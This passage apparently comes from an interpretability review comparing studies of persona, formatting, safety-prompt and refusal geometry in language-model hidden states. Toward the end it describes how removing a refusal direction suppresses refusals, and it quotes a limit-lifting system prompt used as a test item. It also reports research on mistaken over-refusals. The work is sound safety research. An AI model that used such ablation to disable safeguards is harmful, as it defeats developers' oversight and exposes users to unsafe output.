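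These are estimates of intrinsic dimensionality, which can be far lower than the number of straight directions if persona space is curved, as Xu and colleagues believe it is. To support this, they tested whether distances between hidden states could predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. Straight-line distance predicted this correctly 61 to 62 percent of the time. Distance along a path through neighbouring personas, adjusted for how much personas vary in each direction, did so 66 to 68 percent of the time. The gain is consistent but modest, and part of it comes from the adjustment, so some of the several hundred components may reflect curvature and others noise.

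The local estimate can also exceed Lu and colleagues' counts because it gives little weight to how much variance each direction holds. If close neighbours differ along twenty directions, it counts all twenty, even if four of them hold most of the overall variance. And a description that combines a profession, values and a temperament can differ from another in more ways than a one-word role can.

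However, adding detail to a prompt can bring personas closer together. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) started with simple demographic descriptions and added behavioural and psychological details step by step. It averaged final-layer hidden states over the responses and found that the distances between personas shrank as the descriptions grew richer. Smaller distances don't imply fewer directions, but the result does show that 2,000 detailed descriptions and 275 named roles are not interchangeable samples of the same space.

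### Counting directions by removing them

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, counted directions without a spectrum. They took 350 mathematics problems and gave each to a model twice, once with the instruction "You are an assistant" and once with a persona added, such as an assistant that uses emoji. For each input they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens, including those of the instruction. They then applied iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020 that works as follows:

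1. Train a linear classifier to tell the hidden states with the persona from those without it. The classifier's weights form a vector *w*, and its decision depends on how far a hidden state extends along *w*.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state *h* by replacing it with *h* − (*h*·*w*/|*w*|²)*w*. The new hidden states no longer vary along *w*.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the classifier does no better than guessing.

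At layer 20 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the number of directions removed ranged from 18 for a frustrated assistant to 23 for one that answers only in Chinese. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lowest count was 26, for an assistant that refuses to answer, and the highest was 36, for the one that answers only in Chinese.

Malik and ElSherief measured how many directions reveal the presence of *one* persona across many problems, not how many separate different personas. Their count for using emoji in Llama, 22, can therefore exceed the 19 directions that hundreds of roles need for most of their variance in a larger Llama model. The averages for Malik and ElSherief's six personas could differ from one another along at most five directions. The six counts for Llama add up to 127, but this sum doesn't show how many directions the personas use together. The total would be 127 if their directions were all independent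 and only 23 if the smaller sets lay inside the largest.

The method also ignores how much variance a direction accounts for. Each direction adds one to the count, whether it separates the two groups perfectly or only slightly better than chance. The count can therefore be high even when the persona has a very simple effect.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and a persona adds exactly (1, 1) to every state, so the shift has a single direction. The content of the problems also scatters the states, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. The best classifier for separating states with and without the persona relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the two groups barely overlap, and is nearly always right. After we remove its direction, the groups still differ by 1 along the first coordinate. If the scatter follows a bell curve,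 a new classifier can be right about 60 percent of the time, so the procedure removes a second direction and counts two directions even though the persona added only one. With thousands of coordinates, the same mechanism could add many more rounds.

The count can also be too low, because a linear classifier misses differences that don't lie along a straight line. After Malik and ElSherief removed every direction they could find in Llama, linear classifiers were close to chance on new examples, but two kinds of non-linear classifier still identified the persona 63 to 79 percent of the time.

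The averages also include the instruction's own words, so a classifier could partly succeed by detecting the phrase "uses emoji" rather than the change that the phrase causes in the rest of the input. The researchers tried using only the last token, but kept the full average because it gave them stronger control over the model's behaviour. That was sensible for their purpose, but it makes the ranks harder to interpret as a measure of what a persona does to a model.

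The most relevant estimates of how many directions separate roles are those by Lu and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, which come from large sets of roles. The trait studies are a useful comparison. The other counts concern narrower sets, local structure or single personas.

| Study | Vectors | Measure | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 377 to 463 role vectors in each of three models | 70% count | 4, 8 and 19 |
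| Lu and colleagues | About 240 trait vectors in each of the same models | 70% count | 4, 4 and 7 |
| Qin and colleagues | 75 social roles in each of four models | Participation ratio | 3.39 to 8.56 |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 trait directions in one model | Participation ratio | 5.16 |
| Geng and colleagues | The same 385 directions | 90% count | 21 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Eight reasoning roles in each of four models | Participation ratio, without centring | 1.85 to 3.74 |
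| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas in each of three models | Intrinsic dimensionality | 15 to 23 |
| Xu and colleagues | The same personas | 99% count | 200 to 500 |
| Malik and ElSherief | Inputs with and without one persona, for six personas in each of two models | Directions removed before a classifier fails | 18 to 23 and 26 to 36 |

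## Is there one dominant direction, and does it run from assistant to character?

In the three models with counts of 4, 8 and 19, the direction along which the role vectors vary most runs from theatrical characters, such as *trickster* and *ghost*, to professional roles, such as *evaluator*. The default Assistant vector lies at the professional end, so Lu and colleagues interpret this first component, PC1, as a measure of how closely a role resembles the Assistant. This interpretation fits their main results well, but PC1 did not distinguish the Assistant from other roles in a fourth model, and researchers who used other lists of prompts found different leading directions.

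### Why PC1 looks like a scale of resemblance to the Assistant

To interpret a component, Lu and colleagues looked at which role vectors align most closely with it, in either direction. The table gives three of the five roles they list for each end.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | *bohemian, trickster, bard* to *engineer, analyst, researcher* | *bohemian, wanderer, trickster* to *evaluator, examiner, reviewer* | *ghost, hermit, wraith* to *interpreter, tutor, evaluator* |
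| PC2 | *chef, bartender, playwright* to *synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist* | *swarm, hive, egregore* to *procrastinator, amateur, teenager* | *avatar, egregore, swarm* to *teenager, amateur, fool* |
| PC3 | *archaeologist, collector, composer* to *teacher, tutor, instructor* | *caregiver, counselor, empath* to *hacker, spy, saboteur* | *idealist, survivor, blogger* to *robot, mathematician, virus* |

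(An egregore, in occult writing, is a being that arises from the shared thoughts of a group.)

PC1 is the only component whose ends look alike in all three models, as expected from the high correlations between the models. Lu and colleagues suggest that PC2 runs from collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic in Gemma. Their labels for PC3, each followed by a question mark, differ in every model: solitary to relational in Gemma, empathetic to blunt in Qwen, and passionate to robotic in Llama.

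The agreement on PC1 doesn't show that the three models arrived at the same scale independently, because they all received the same role prompts and questions. Answers given in the role of a ghost will differ from those given in the role of a consultant in much the same ways whichever model writes them.

The position of the default Assistant is stronger evidence, because nothing in the calculation of PC1 forces the Assistant to one end. Lu and colleagues computed the components from the role vectors and only afterwards checked where the default vector fell. For each of the ten leading components, they measured its distance from the nearer end of the roles' range as a fraction of that range, so 0 means level with the outermost role and 0.5 means halfway between the ends. The distance was 0.03 on PC1 and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine.

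This result also shows that PC1 doesn't separate prompts with a role instruction from those without one. "Act as a consultant" is a role instruction, but it leaves the model near the default Assistant on PC1, while "act as a bard" moves it far away.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant vector minus the average of the role vectors from full role-play. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. The squared cosine is the share of the axis's squared length that lies along PC1, so this share is more than half at the middle layer and more than 36 percent at every layer.

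Whether 0.71 is impressive depends on the comparison. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. But role vectors are far from random with respect to PC1, which is by definition the line that fits their differences best. Let dᵢ be the difference between role i's vector and the average role vector, and u₁ a vector of length 1 along PC1. The share of the variance on PC1 is then

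p₁ = Σ(dᵢ·u₁)² / Σ|dᵢ|²

The right-hand side is the average squared cosine between the roles' differences and PC1, with longer differences counting for more. If PC1 accounts for 46 percent of the variance, a typical role has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it, so the Assistant Axis's 0.71 would hardly stand out. If PC1 accounts for 20 percent, a typical role's cosine is about 0.45, and the Assistant Axis is clearly more aligned with PC1 than most roles are.

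### How much of the variance does PC1 hold?

Lu and colleagues plot the variance of every component but don't state PC1's share in their text. We can estimate its range from the number of components needed to reach 70% of the variance, which is 4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. PC1 is the largest component, so it must explain at least an equal share of that 70%, or 17.5% of the variance in Gemma, 8.8% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama. It explains less than 70% in all three models, because each needed more than one component to reach that level.

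These limits allow a wide range of values for PC1's share of the variance. Llama's count of 19 would fit a PC1 with half the variance and eighteen more components with about 1.1 percent each. It would also fit a PC1 with 30 percent and eighteen more components with about 2.2 percent each. PC1 would be many times larger than any other component in either case, but in the second case most of the differences between roles would lie outside PC1.

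Qin and colleagues and Geng and colleagues found first components that explained between 31 and 53 percent of the variance, including 46 percent in Qwen3-32B. A third to a half therefore seems typical. The first component is much larger than any other, but it doesn't account for most of the differences between roles.

Distance from the Assistant isn't confined to PC1 either. Lu and colleagues also ranked the roles by their cosine with the default Assistant vector. In Llama, the five least similar roles were *procrastinator*, *fool*, *hoarder*, *narcissist* and *zealot*. None of them is among the five roles at the theatrical end of PC1, but *procrastinator* and *fool* are among the five at one end of PC2. In Gemma and Qwen, too, the five least similar roles don't overlap with the five at the theatrical end of PC1. Short lists drawn from 275 roles can differ even when the full rankings largely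 agree, but if PC1 measured only resemblance to the Assistant, the two lists should overlap somewhat.

Two other results support the original reading. When Lu and colleagues used traits instead of roles, PC1 ran from traits such as *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* to traits such as *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter*. They see the calm end as the Assistant's, based on what they would expect of an assistant. PC1 stands out less among traits than among roles. Its lowest correlation between two models was just above 0.81, while the PC3s of Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.91.

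Demir found a similar ordering with a different method in a five-week project for BlueDot's Technical AI Safety Project Sprint (January 2026). She used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once, and then computed principal components from those features. Assistant-like roles again fell at one end of PC1 and heavily theatrical ones at the other.

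### Did the direction exist before the model became an assistant?

Post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, could create an Assistant direction or make use of one the model had already learned from ordinary text. Lu and colleagues favour the second explanation, mainly because the first three components are very similar in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B.

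The default Assistant vector also fell at one end of PC1 in the base version. The roles at that end were *engineer*, *reviewer*, *planner*, *detective* and *evaluator*, and those at the other were *bohemian*, *hermit*, *wind*, *wraith* and *bard*. (The table comparing the two versions seems to have its column headings swapped, because the roles under "Base" match those in the main results for the tuned model.) Each role's base and tuned vectors had a cosine above 0.99. This probably adds little, because averages over hundreds of answers have a lot in common whatever the role, so the vectors for two different roles might be almost as similar.

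The weak point is again that the base model only read answers the tuned model had written, so post-training had already determined how far each answer departed from the Assistant's usual manner. The difference between a reviewer's measured prose and a bard's extravagant prose may well be the largest in the set.

The comparison shows that a model without assistant training can distinguish these texts along nearly the same direction, but that direction might not be dominant among characters that the base model wrote itself. Text that neither version wrote, such as dialogue from novels, would make a fairer test.

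One result from Lu and colleagues does not rely on borrowed answers. When they steered base models along the Assistant Axis of the tuned versions, the models completed "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of religious callings. So the direction already had a related meaning in the base models, though it may not have been their main persona direction.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account of why this might happen. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, which it does better if it can represent what each would say. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Alternatively, post-training might build the Assistant from scratch, with internal representations unrelated to those of other characters.

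Marks and his co-authors cite research in which features found in a base model usually carry over to the tuned version. They also point to answers in which a chatbot describes itself as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

The account fits the Assistant's position among consultants and reviewers, inside the range that the roles cover. But it doesn't predict that PC1 would separate the Assistant from other characters, because post-training could select one character from a large repertoire that varied mostly by age, mood or period. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Lindsey co-wrote both their paper and *The Assistant Axis*, so the two don't independently support each other.

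### Character or writing style?

The roles at the far end of PC1 call for ornate language. A *wraith* will probably speak in images and riddles, while a *consultant*, a *reviewer* and the default Assistant write explanatory prose. Each role vector is an average of the hidden states over the words of the answers, so PC1 may partly measure how theatrical the writing is.

A model's position along the direction varies with what the conversation is about. Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in conversations with no role instruction. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code, and moved away from it when the user sought emotional support or asked about the nature of AI. Positions along PC1 showed a broadly similar pattern.

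The researchers also converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors with a separate embedding model and used them to predict where the next response would fall on the Assistant Axis. The messages explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the response's position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Requests for checklists kept responses near the Assistant, while requests for a rougher and more ironic voice moved them away. We would see this pattern if the axis measured style, but we could also see it if the axis measured character and such messages changed the persona the model adopts.

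Beckmann and Butlin found that the direction responds to the user's words as well as the model's. They took a conversation in which a user leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, and compared a normal run with one in which they held the hidden states near the Assistant end of the direction whenever the model was writing. The user's messages fell at almost the same positions along the direction in both runs. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model uses this direction to represent the user while it processes the user's words. The result comes from a single conversation, but it suggests that the direction describes the author or the manner of whatever text the model is processing, not only the model's own character.

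A character's position on the axis is also a poor guide to its values. Lu and colleagues note that *angel* and *demon* lie at similar distances from the Assistant, although the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. Both characters are supernatural and probably speak in a lofty style.

Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because steering away from the Assistant end also made models more likely to claim a human name or a life history. Prompts for a plain-spoken ghost and a theatrical consultant would help to test whether PC1 measures style or distance from the Assistant's identity. If it measures style, the consultant should land near the bard. If it measures distance from that identity, the ghost should stay far from the Assistant end despite its plain speech.

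### Two vectors for one role

Part of PC1's size may come from the roles that have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play. These pairs make up more than half of the vectors in every model, and the two vectors in a pair differ mainly in how much of the Assistant remains.

The pairs probably add variance along the direction in question, though this is an inference from the procedure. Suppose full role-play moves every vector a distance s along one direction, compared with partial role-play, and a fraction f of the vectors come from full role-play. If the roles are otherwise spread the same way in both groups, the split adds f(1 − f)s² to the variance along that direction. With equal groups, a move of two within-group standard deviations would double the variance.

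The real groups probably also differ in their roles, which would increase the effect. Lu and colleagues observed that models usually take on roles such as *lawyer* or *debugger* while still identifying as an AI. Partial vectors may therefore be more common for professional roles, and full vectors for roles such as *ghost* or *bard*. PC1 would then reflect both the kind of role and whether the model identifies as an AI.

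Lu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with one vector per role, using only answers that are fully in character. If PC1's share of the variance fell sharply, that would show that the paired vectors had inflated it. The order of the roles would probably stay much the same, since it is hard to see how the pairs alone could put *trickster* and *evaluator* at opposite ends.

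### Other prompts, other leading directions

Lu and colleagues report an exception in Llama 3.1 70B, where PC1 did not clearly distinguish Assistant-like personas and the default Assistant vector did not fall at either end. PC1 does mark the Assistant in Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size. The two models probably share their pre-training. If so, post-training made the Assistant direction the first component in the later model. The direction could still have existed before post-training, but pre-training would not determine its rank.

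Which direction comes first depends at least as much on the set of prompts as on the model, because a contrast that barely occurs in the prompts can't come first. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives an example without any roles. It compared vectors for 171 emotions, and the first principal component (PC1) ran from emotions such as *cheerful* to emotions such as *terrified*. PC1 held 26.7 percent of the variance, compared with 13.4 percent for PC2 and 11.6 percent for PC3.

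| Study | What the vectors represent | What PC1 separates |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 275 human and non-human roles | Theatrical from professional roles |
| Qin and colleagues | 75 social roles | Individuals from large institutions and world figures |
| Mahadik and Skapars | Eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant | Deceptive from honest personas |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 pairs of opposite traits | High from low intellectual refinement |
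| Malik and ElSherief | Six instructions, such as using emoji | An assistant that refuses from one that is frustrated |
| *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* | 171 emotions | Pleasant from unpleasant emotions |

The comparison with Qin and colleagues is the most informative because both teams tested Qwen3-32B in nearly the same way. They differed mainly in their lists of roles, and that difference was enough to change PC1 from a scale of theatricality to a scale of social size.

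The scale of social size could overlap with the Assistant Axis even though the two have different labels, because a world institution probably answers in a more measured voice than a worried parent. Measuring the overlap would require computing the cosine between the two directions in the same model.

Mahadik and Skapars chose professional roles for both their deceptive personas, such as a *broker* and a *spin doctor*, and their honest ones, such as an *archivist* and an *ombudsman*. None is a theatrical character such as a ghost, so a principal component could capture little variation in theatricality. Their default assistant still lay near the honest group on PC1.

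This complicates the argument based on the Assistant's position on PC1. Developers train assistants to be honest, calm, helpful and clear, so a default assistant should lie towards one end of many scales. Finding it at the end of PC1 therefore doesn't prove that PC1 measures resemblance to the Assistant as such. However, Lu and colleagues' default vector was not extreme on the other nine components, which supports their interpretation.

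The other two sets of prompts are weaker counterexamples. Geng and colleagues subtracted one end of each trait from the other, which cancels anything that playing a character adds to both ends, so their method could not have found a direction from assistant to character. PC1 was intellectual refinement and PC2 was social warmth, two dimensions that psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another.

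Malik and ElSherief interpret their PC1 as how much an instruction constrains behaviour. PC2 separates an assistant that answers in Chinese from one with an Indian identity, and PC3 separates one that uses emoji from one that uses capital letters. The order of the six personas along PC1 was fairly stable across layers, with average rank correlations of 0.88 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. But a single persona defines each end of each component, and many other labels would fit six points equally well.

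### Defining the direction without PC1

To avoid these difficulties, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis by subtraction, which always gives a direction from the average character to the default Assistant. They advise others to do the same because PC1 may not correspond to the Assistant in every model. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the Assistant and its personas with sparse autoencoders, also builds its axis from a difference of averages. In the original abstract of *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues call the axis the "leading component" of persona space. In their abstract for the ICML conference, they report only that they find such an axis in several models.

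The contrast vector is the safer definition of the Assistant Axis, but a vector like it can be computed for any role in any model. Subtracting the average role vector from the pirate's vector, for example, would give a pirate axis. The existence of the contrast vector is therefore not a discovery, unlike the meaning of PC1. We have to measure how much the roles vary along the Assistant Axis to know whether it is a major direction.

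If the Assistant Axis has cosine c with PC1, and PC1 holds a share p₁ of the variance, then the share along the Assistant Axis is at least c²p₁ and at most p₁. At the middle layer, where c is above 0.71, the lower limit is at least half of PC1's share. If PC1 held 46 percent in Qwen, for instance, the Assistant Axis would account for between 23 and 46 percent, which is a lot for one direction chosen without regard to variance. The lower limit could be far smaller in Llama 3.1 70B, where PC1 points in a different direction from the Assistant Axis.

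The contrast vector also depends on the list of roles, because it is computed using their average. Replacing half of the ghost and bard roles with accountants would move that average closer to the Assistant and somewhat change the direction of the axis. An axis built from theatrical roles may give little information about a character who is dishonest in plain language.

The evidence supports a large direction with the default Assistant near one end. It is the largest direction in three of the four models when the list of roles mixes professions with fantastical characters. It is still unclear whether this direction measures identity or style, and whether it would also be the largest among the prompts developers usually write, which ask for valid JSON or a polite refusal far more often than for a fantastical character.

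## Do formatting, safety and subject instructions behave like personas?

Formatting instructions change a model's hidden states at nearly as many layers as personas do, subject instructions at about half as many, and safety instructions at very few. These results come from Usama and Chang, who compared 20 system prompts in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, their measure leaves out any shift that is the same for every token, and research on refusal suggests that safety prompts cause roughly this kind of shift.

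### How many layers does each kind of prompt change?

The 20 prompts fall into five categories of four. For every query and layer, Usama and Chang compared the query's hidden states with and without the prompt, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be the table of hidden states without the prompt and Y the table with it. Each has one row per token, and both are centred over the tokens. Then

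CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. We get the same number if we list the inner products between all pairs of tokens in each run and take the cosine between the two lists. CKA is 1 when the tokens keep the same arrangement relative to one another, apart from overall size, and it falls as the arrangement changes.

Suppose four tokens have the hidden states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). CKA stays at 1 if a prompt adds (5, 5) to all four states or rotates the whole arrangement by 90 degrees. If a prompt instead moves the last two states to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the shape of the arrangement changes and CKA drops to 0.86.

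Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the queries and defined a prompt's penetration as the share of layers where this average is below 0.95. The table gives the results for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | Example | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
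| Subject | "You are a medical doctor specializing in cardiology." | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

The gap between personas and safety prompts persisted in larger models. In LLaMA 3.1 70B, the figures were 81.5 percent for personas and 9.1 percent for safety prompts. In Qwen 2.5 72B, they were 33.0 and 5.1 percent. Prompt length can't explain the gap, because the safety prompts were slightly longer, averaging 15.0 tokens compared with 13.8 for the personas.

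The categories overlap, though, because all four subject prompts also assign a role (doctor, lawyer, physics professor or chef). None simply restricts the subject, as "Discuss only cardiology" would. The difference between 50.3 and 26.2 percent is therefore between two kinds of role. It fits Lu and colleagues' finding that professional roles lie closer to the default Assistant than theatrical ones do.

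Two of the four personas also contain formatting instructions, since the Shakespearean actor has to answer in iambic pentameter and the Python programmer has to write only code. These two had the highest penetration, at 61.2 and 54.5 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for the grumpy old man and 36.2 percent for the kindergarten teacher. Usama and Chang think penetration depends on how far the requested style departs from the model's usual one, which would explain why formatting instructions and personas have such similar penetration.

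They also tested whether the changed layers affect the output. They ran each model with a system prompt but replaced its hidden states at the five most changed layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the output more than the same replacement at the five least changed layers. The test used ten coding questions and measured what fraction of the lines looked like code, so it supports penetration as a measure of formatting effects but is not evidence about safety prompts.

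### Penetration across model families and sizes

In the Qwen 2.5 family, overall penetration rose from 3.6 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 13.9 percent at 3 billion and 17.9 percent at 7 billion. It then levelled off, reaching 18.8 percent at 14 billion, 19.4 percent at 32 billion and 20.1 percent at 72 billion. In the LLaMA family, it rose from 35.7 percent at 3 billion parameters to 59.4 percent at 8 billion and 64.2 percent at 70 billion. The three LLaMA models differ in more than size, since the 8-billion model is Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model derived from LLaMA 3.1.

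Model family mattered more than size. OLMo-2-7B had the highest figure, 68.8 percent, more than three times that of a Qwen model ten times as large. The two Gemma 2 models had nearly the same figure, 46.2 percent at 2 billion parameters and 45.2 percent at 9 billion. Usama and Chang acknowledge that models also format system prompts differently, which makes comparisons between families less certain.

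The overall figures don't quite match their stated definition. If each were an average over a model's 20 prompts, the mean for the 14 smaller models, 33.3 percent, should equal the mean of the five categories, 26.6 percent. Each of the 14 figures also corresponds to a whole number of layers. Usama and Chang therefore probably averaged CKA over the prompts before applying the threshold. If so, a few prompts with large effects can bring a layer's average below 0.95 even if most prompts hardly change it.

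To justify the threshold, they compared halves of the data recorded under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. By these figures, 0.95 is about 16 standard deviations below the average, since (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 ≈ 16, but they report "approximately 300 standard deviations".

Sixteen standard deviations is still far too many for noise to explain, so layers below the threshold have almost certainly changed. But a layer with a CKA of 0.96 counts as unchanged, even though it would be about 12 standard deviations below the level for identical prompts. Low penetration therefore means that a prompt caused few *large* changes. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 barely changed the ranking of the models, but it raised the highest penetration figure from 54.5 to 81.8 percent.

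### How many directions does one prompt's shift use?

Usama and Chang also computed the entropy effective rank of each prompt's shifts across a query's tokens, at each model's middle layer. Prompts with higher penetration tended to have lower rank, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.79 across models. This means that the prompts that changed the most layers, mainly personas and formatting instructions, tended to shift hidden states in fewer directions.

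The size of the shift predicted penetration better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.95. When Usama and Chang controlled for size, the correlation between rank and penetration was only 0.11 to 0.25 and not statistically significant. They had reason to expect a stronger correlation, because a layer can amplify one direction far more than the average direction, so a concentrated shift could grow faster than a diffuse one of the same size.

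The data can't rule out a moderate effect of this kind, because with about 20 prompts per model, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.45 to reach the usual level of significance. The effects of size and rank are also hard to separate because the two tend to vary together in these prompts.

This rank describes a single prompt's effect, so it has no fixed relation to the 4, 8 and 19 directions that Lu and colleagues found between roles.

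### How can a prompt be easy to detect but hardly change the geometry?

Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify a prompt's category from the activation shift it caused, using 1,900 shifts from 100 queries under each of the 19 non-empty prompts. The classifiers averaged 97.8 percent accuracy and reached at least 85 percent at every layer of the 14 smaller models, compared with 21 percent by chance. They conclude that the model registers a safety prompt but does not "deeply" act on it.

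A simpler explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Suppose a safety prompt adds (0.5, 0) to every token of every query, and a formatting prompt adds (0, 0.5). A classifier can tell these shifts apart without error, but CKA is exactly 1 for both prompts because centring removes a vector that all tokens share.

Even a shift that varies from token to token has to be fairly large before CKA drops noticeably. Usama and Chang prove that, for small shifts, 1 − CKA is at most about 2‖E‖²/‖XᵀX‖, where E is the difference between the centred tables. If the tokens vary mostly along one direction, a difference one-tenth the size of X lowers CKA by no more than about 0.02, too little to cross the threshold. The classifier, however, can use a tiny shift as long as it is consistent.

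*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports different results from classifiers and averages. The average shifts for six contrasts between prompts lay mostly along one shared direction, which the paper interprets as a sign that the prompt had been modified. But classifiers trained on the same contrasts used almost perpendicular directions, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 in a Qwen3 model. A classifier uses whatever separates its two groups, and a component that all the contrasts share doesn't help separate them.

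The 97.8 percent may also overstate how much the prompts in a category have in common. Unless Usama and Chang tested the classifier only on prompts left out of its training, it could succeed by recognising 19 individual prompts, without using any feature that safety instructions share.

### A uniform shift can still change behaviour

Shifting all the hidden states by the same amount can change what a model does, even though their positions relative to each other stay the same. Suppose a model refuses any query that lies above 1 along a refusal direction, and a harmful query lies at 1.5, a borderline one at 0.8 and a harmless one at 0.2. A safety prompt that adds 0.3 to all three moves the borderline query to 1.1, so the model now refuses it, but the distances between the queries stay the same.

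Two studies suggest that real safety prompts work somewhat like this. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) found that safety prompts typically move queries in a direction associated with more refusal, even when the queries are harmless. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) studied behaviour and found that prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well its refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. Neither result proves that the shift is uniform, but both make it risky to infer from a penetration of 7.3 percent that safety prompts do little.

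One of the four prompts in Usama and Chang's safety category is permissive: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." They compared its CKA at each layer with that of the three restrictive prompts. The two sequences had an average correlation of 0.997 across the 14 smaller models, and they infer that both kinds of instruction use the same "low-dimensional subspace".

The correlation shows that the two kinds of prompt have their larger and smaller effects at the same layers. It doesn't show that they move the hidden states along the same line, because CKA measures how much a layer changes but not in which direction. Two perpendicular shifts can lower CKA equally. Two small, exactly opposite shifts lower it by nearly the same amount, because the leading term in 1 − CKA depends on the square of the shift. The restrictive and permissive prompts could therefore have the same profile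 whether they act in opposite directions along one line or along two unrelated lines.

To settle the question, we would need the cosine between the two average shifts at each layer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) made a similar comparison for 156 prompts that tell a model to lie. At every layer, it measured the cosine between the direction that represents factuality under an honest prompt and the corresponding direction under a lying prompt. The cosines changed across layers in a consistent pattern for lying and for flattery, but not for hallucination.

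### How many directions does refusal have?

Usama and Chang connect their safety result to a 2024 report by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal. Arditi's team computed this direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals. Later work has kept the idea of a strong shared direction but found that refusal also involves several others.

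In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimising their effect on refusal instead of subtracting averages. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions that uses no negative weights, and mixtures sampled from these cones also controlled refusal. The least effective mixtures became weaker as the researchers added dimensions, so five is not a sharp limit. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

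Perpendicular directions can still interact. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a second one at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. They then searched for directions whose strength didn't change when the others were removed, and still found several. These counts cover directions that can control refusal, and ordinary prompts may use fewer of them.

Different reasons for refusing also give different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for cases such as hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

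As with the eight reasoning roles, the count depends heavily on centring. Eleven vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair have a participation ratio of 3.1 before centring and 10 after. The 11 directions may resemble each other partly because most were computed as differences from the same pool of harmless requests.

Steering along any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, so Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control. But at the strengths used for their main results, the models refused nearly everything along most directions, so differences in refusal rate would be hard to see. The wording of the refusals did differ by direction. For example, the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and the one from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that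 it is not.

With the direction for safety refusals removed, the model rarely refused on safety grounds, but it still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests it had declined before.

Mistaken refusals seem to vary more than justified ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied cases where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a legitimate task, such as translation, because the text contained sensitive phrases. At layer 17, the average direction for these refusals had a cosine of only 0.41 with the one for harmful requests. The hidden states for mistaken refusals also needed more principal components than those for harmful requests to reach 80 percent of the variance. But the mistaken refusals came from several tasks, each with its own standard wording, and hidden states at the middle layers clustered strongly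 by task. Part of the higher count may therefore reflect differences between tasks, such as translating and decrypting, rather than refusal.

The number of refusal directions may also depend on how developers word refusals during training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured the stable rank of refusal shifts in a small OLMo 2 model and found values of around 1 to 3 for sets of 60 harmful prompts. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so it equals 1 when all the shifts lie along one line. Labunets did not centre the shifts, which probably keeps the stable rank low.

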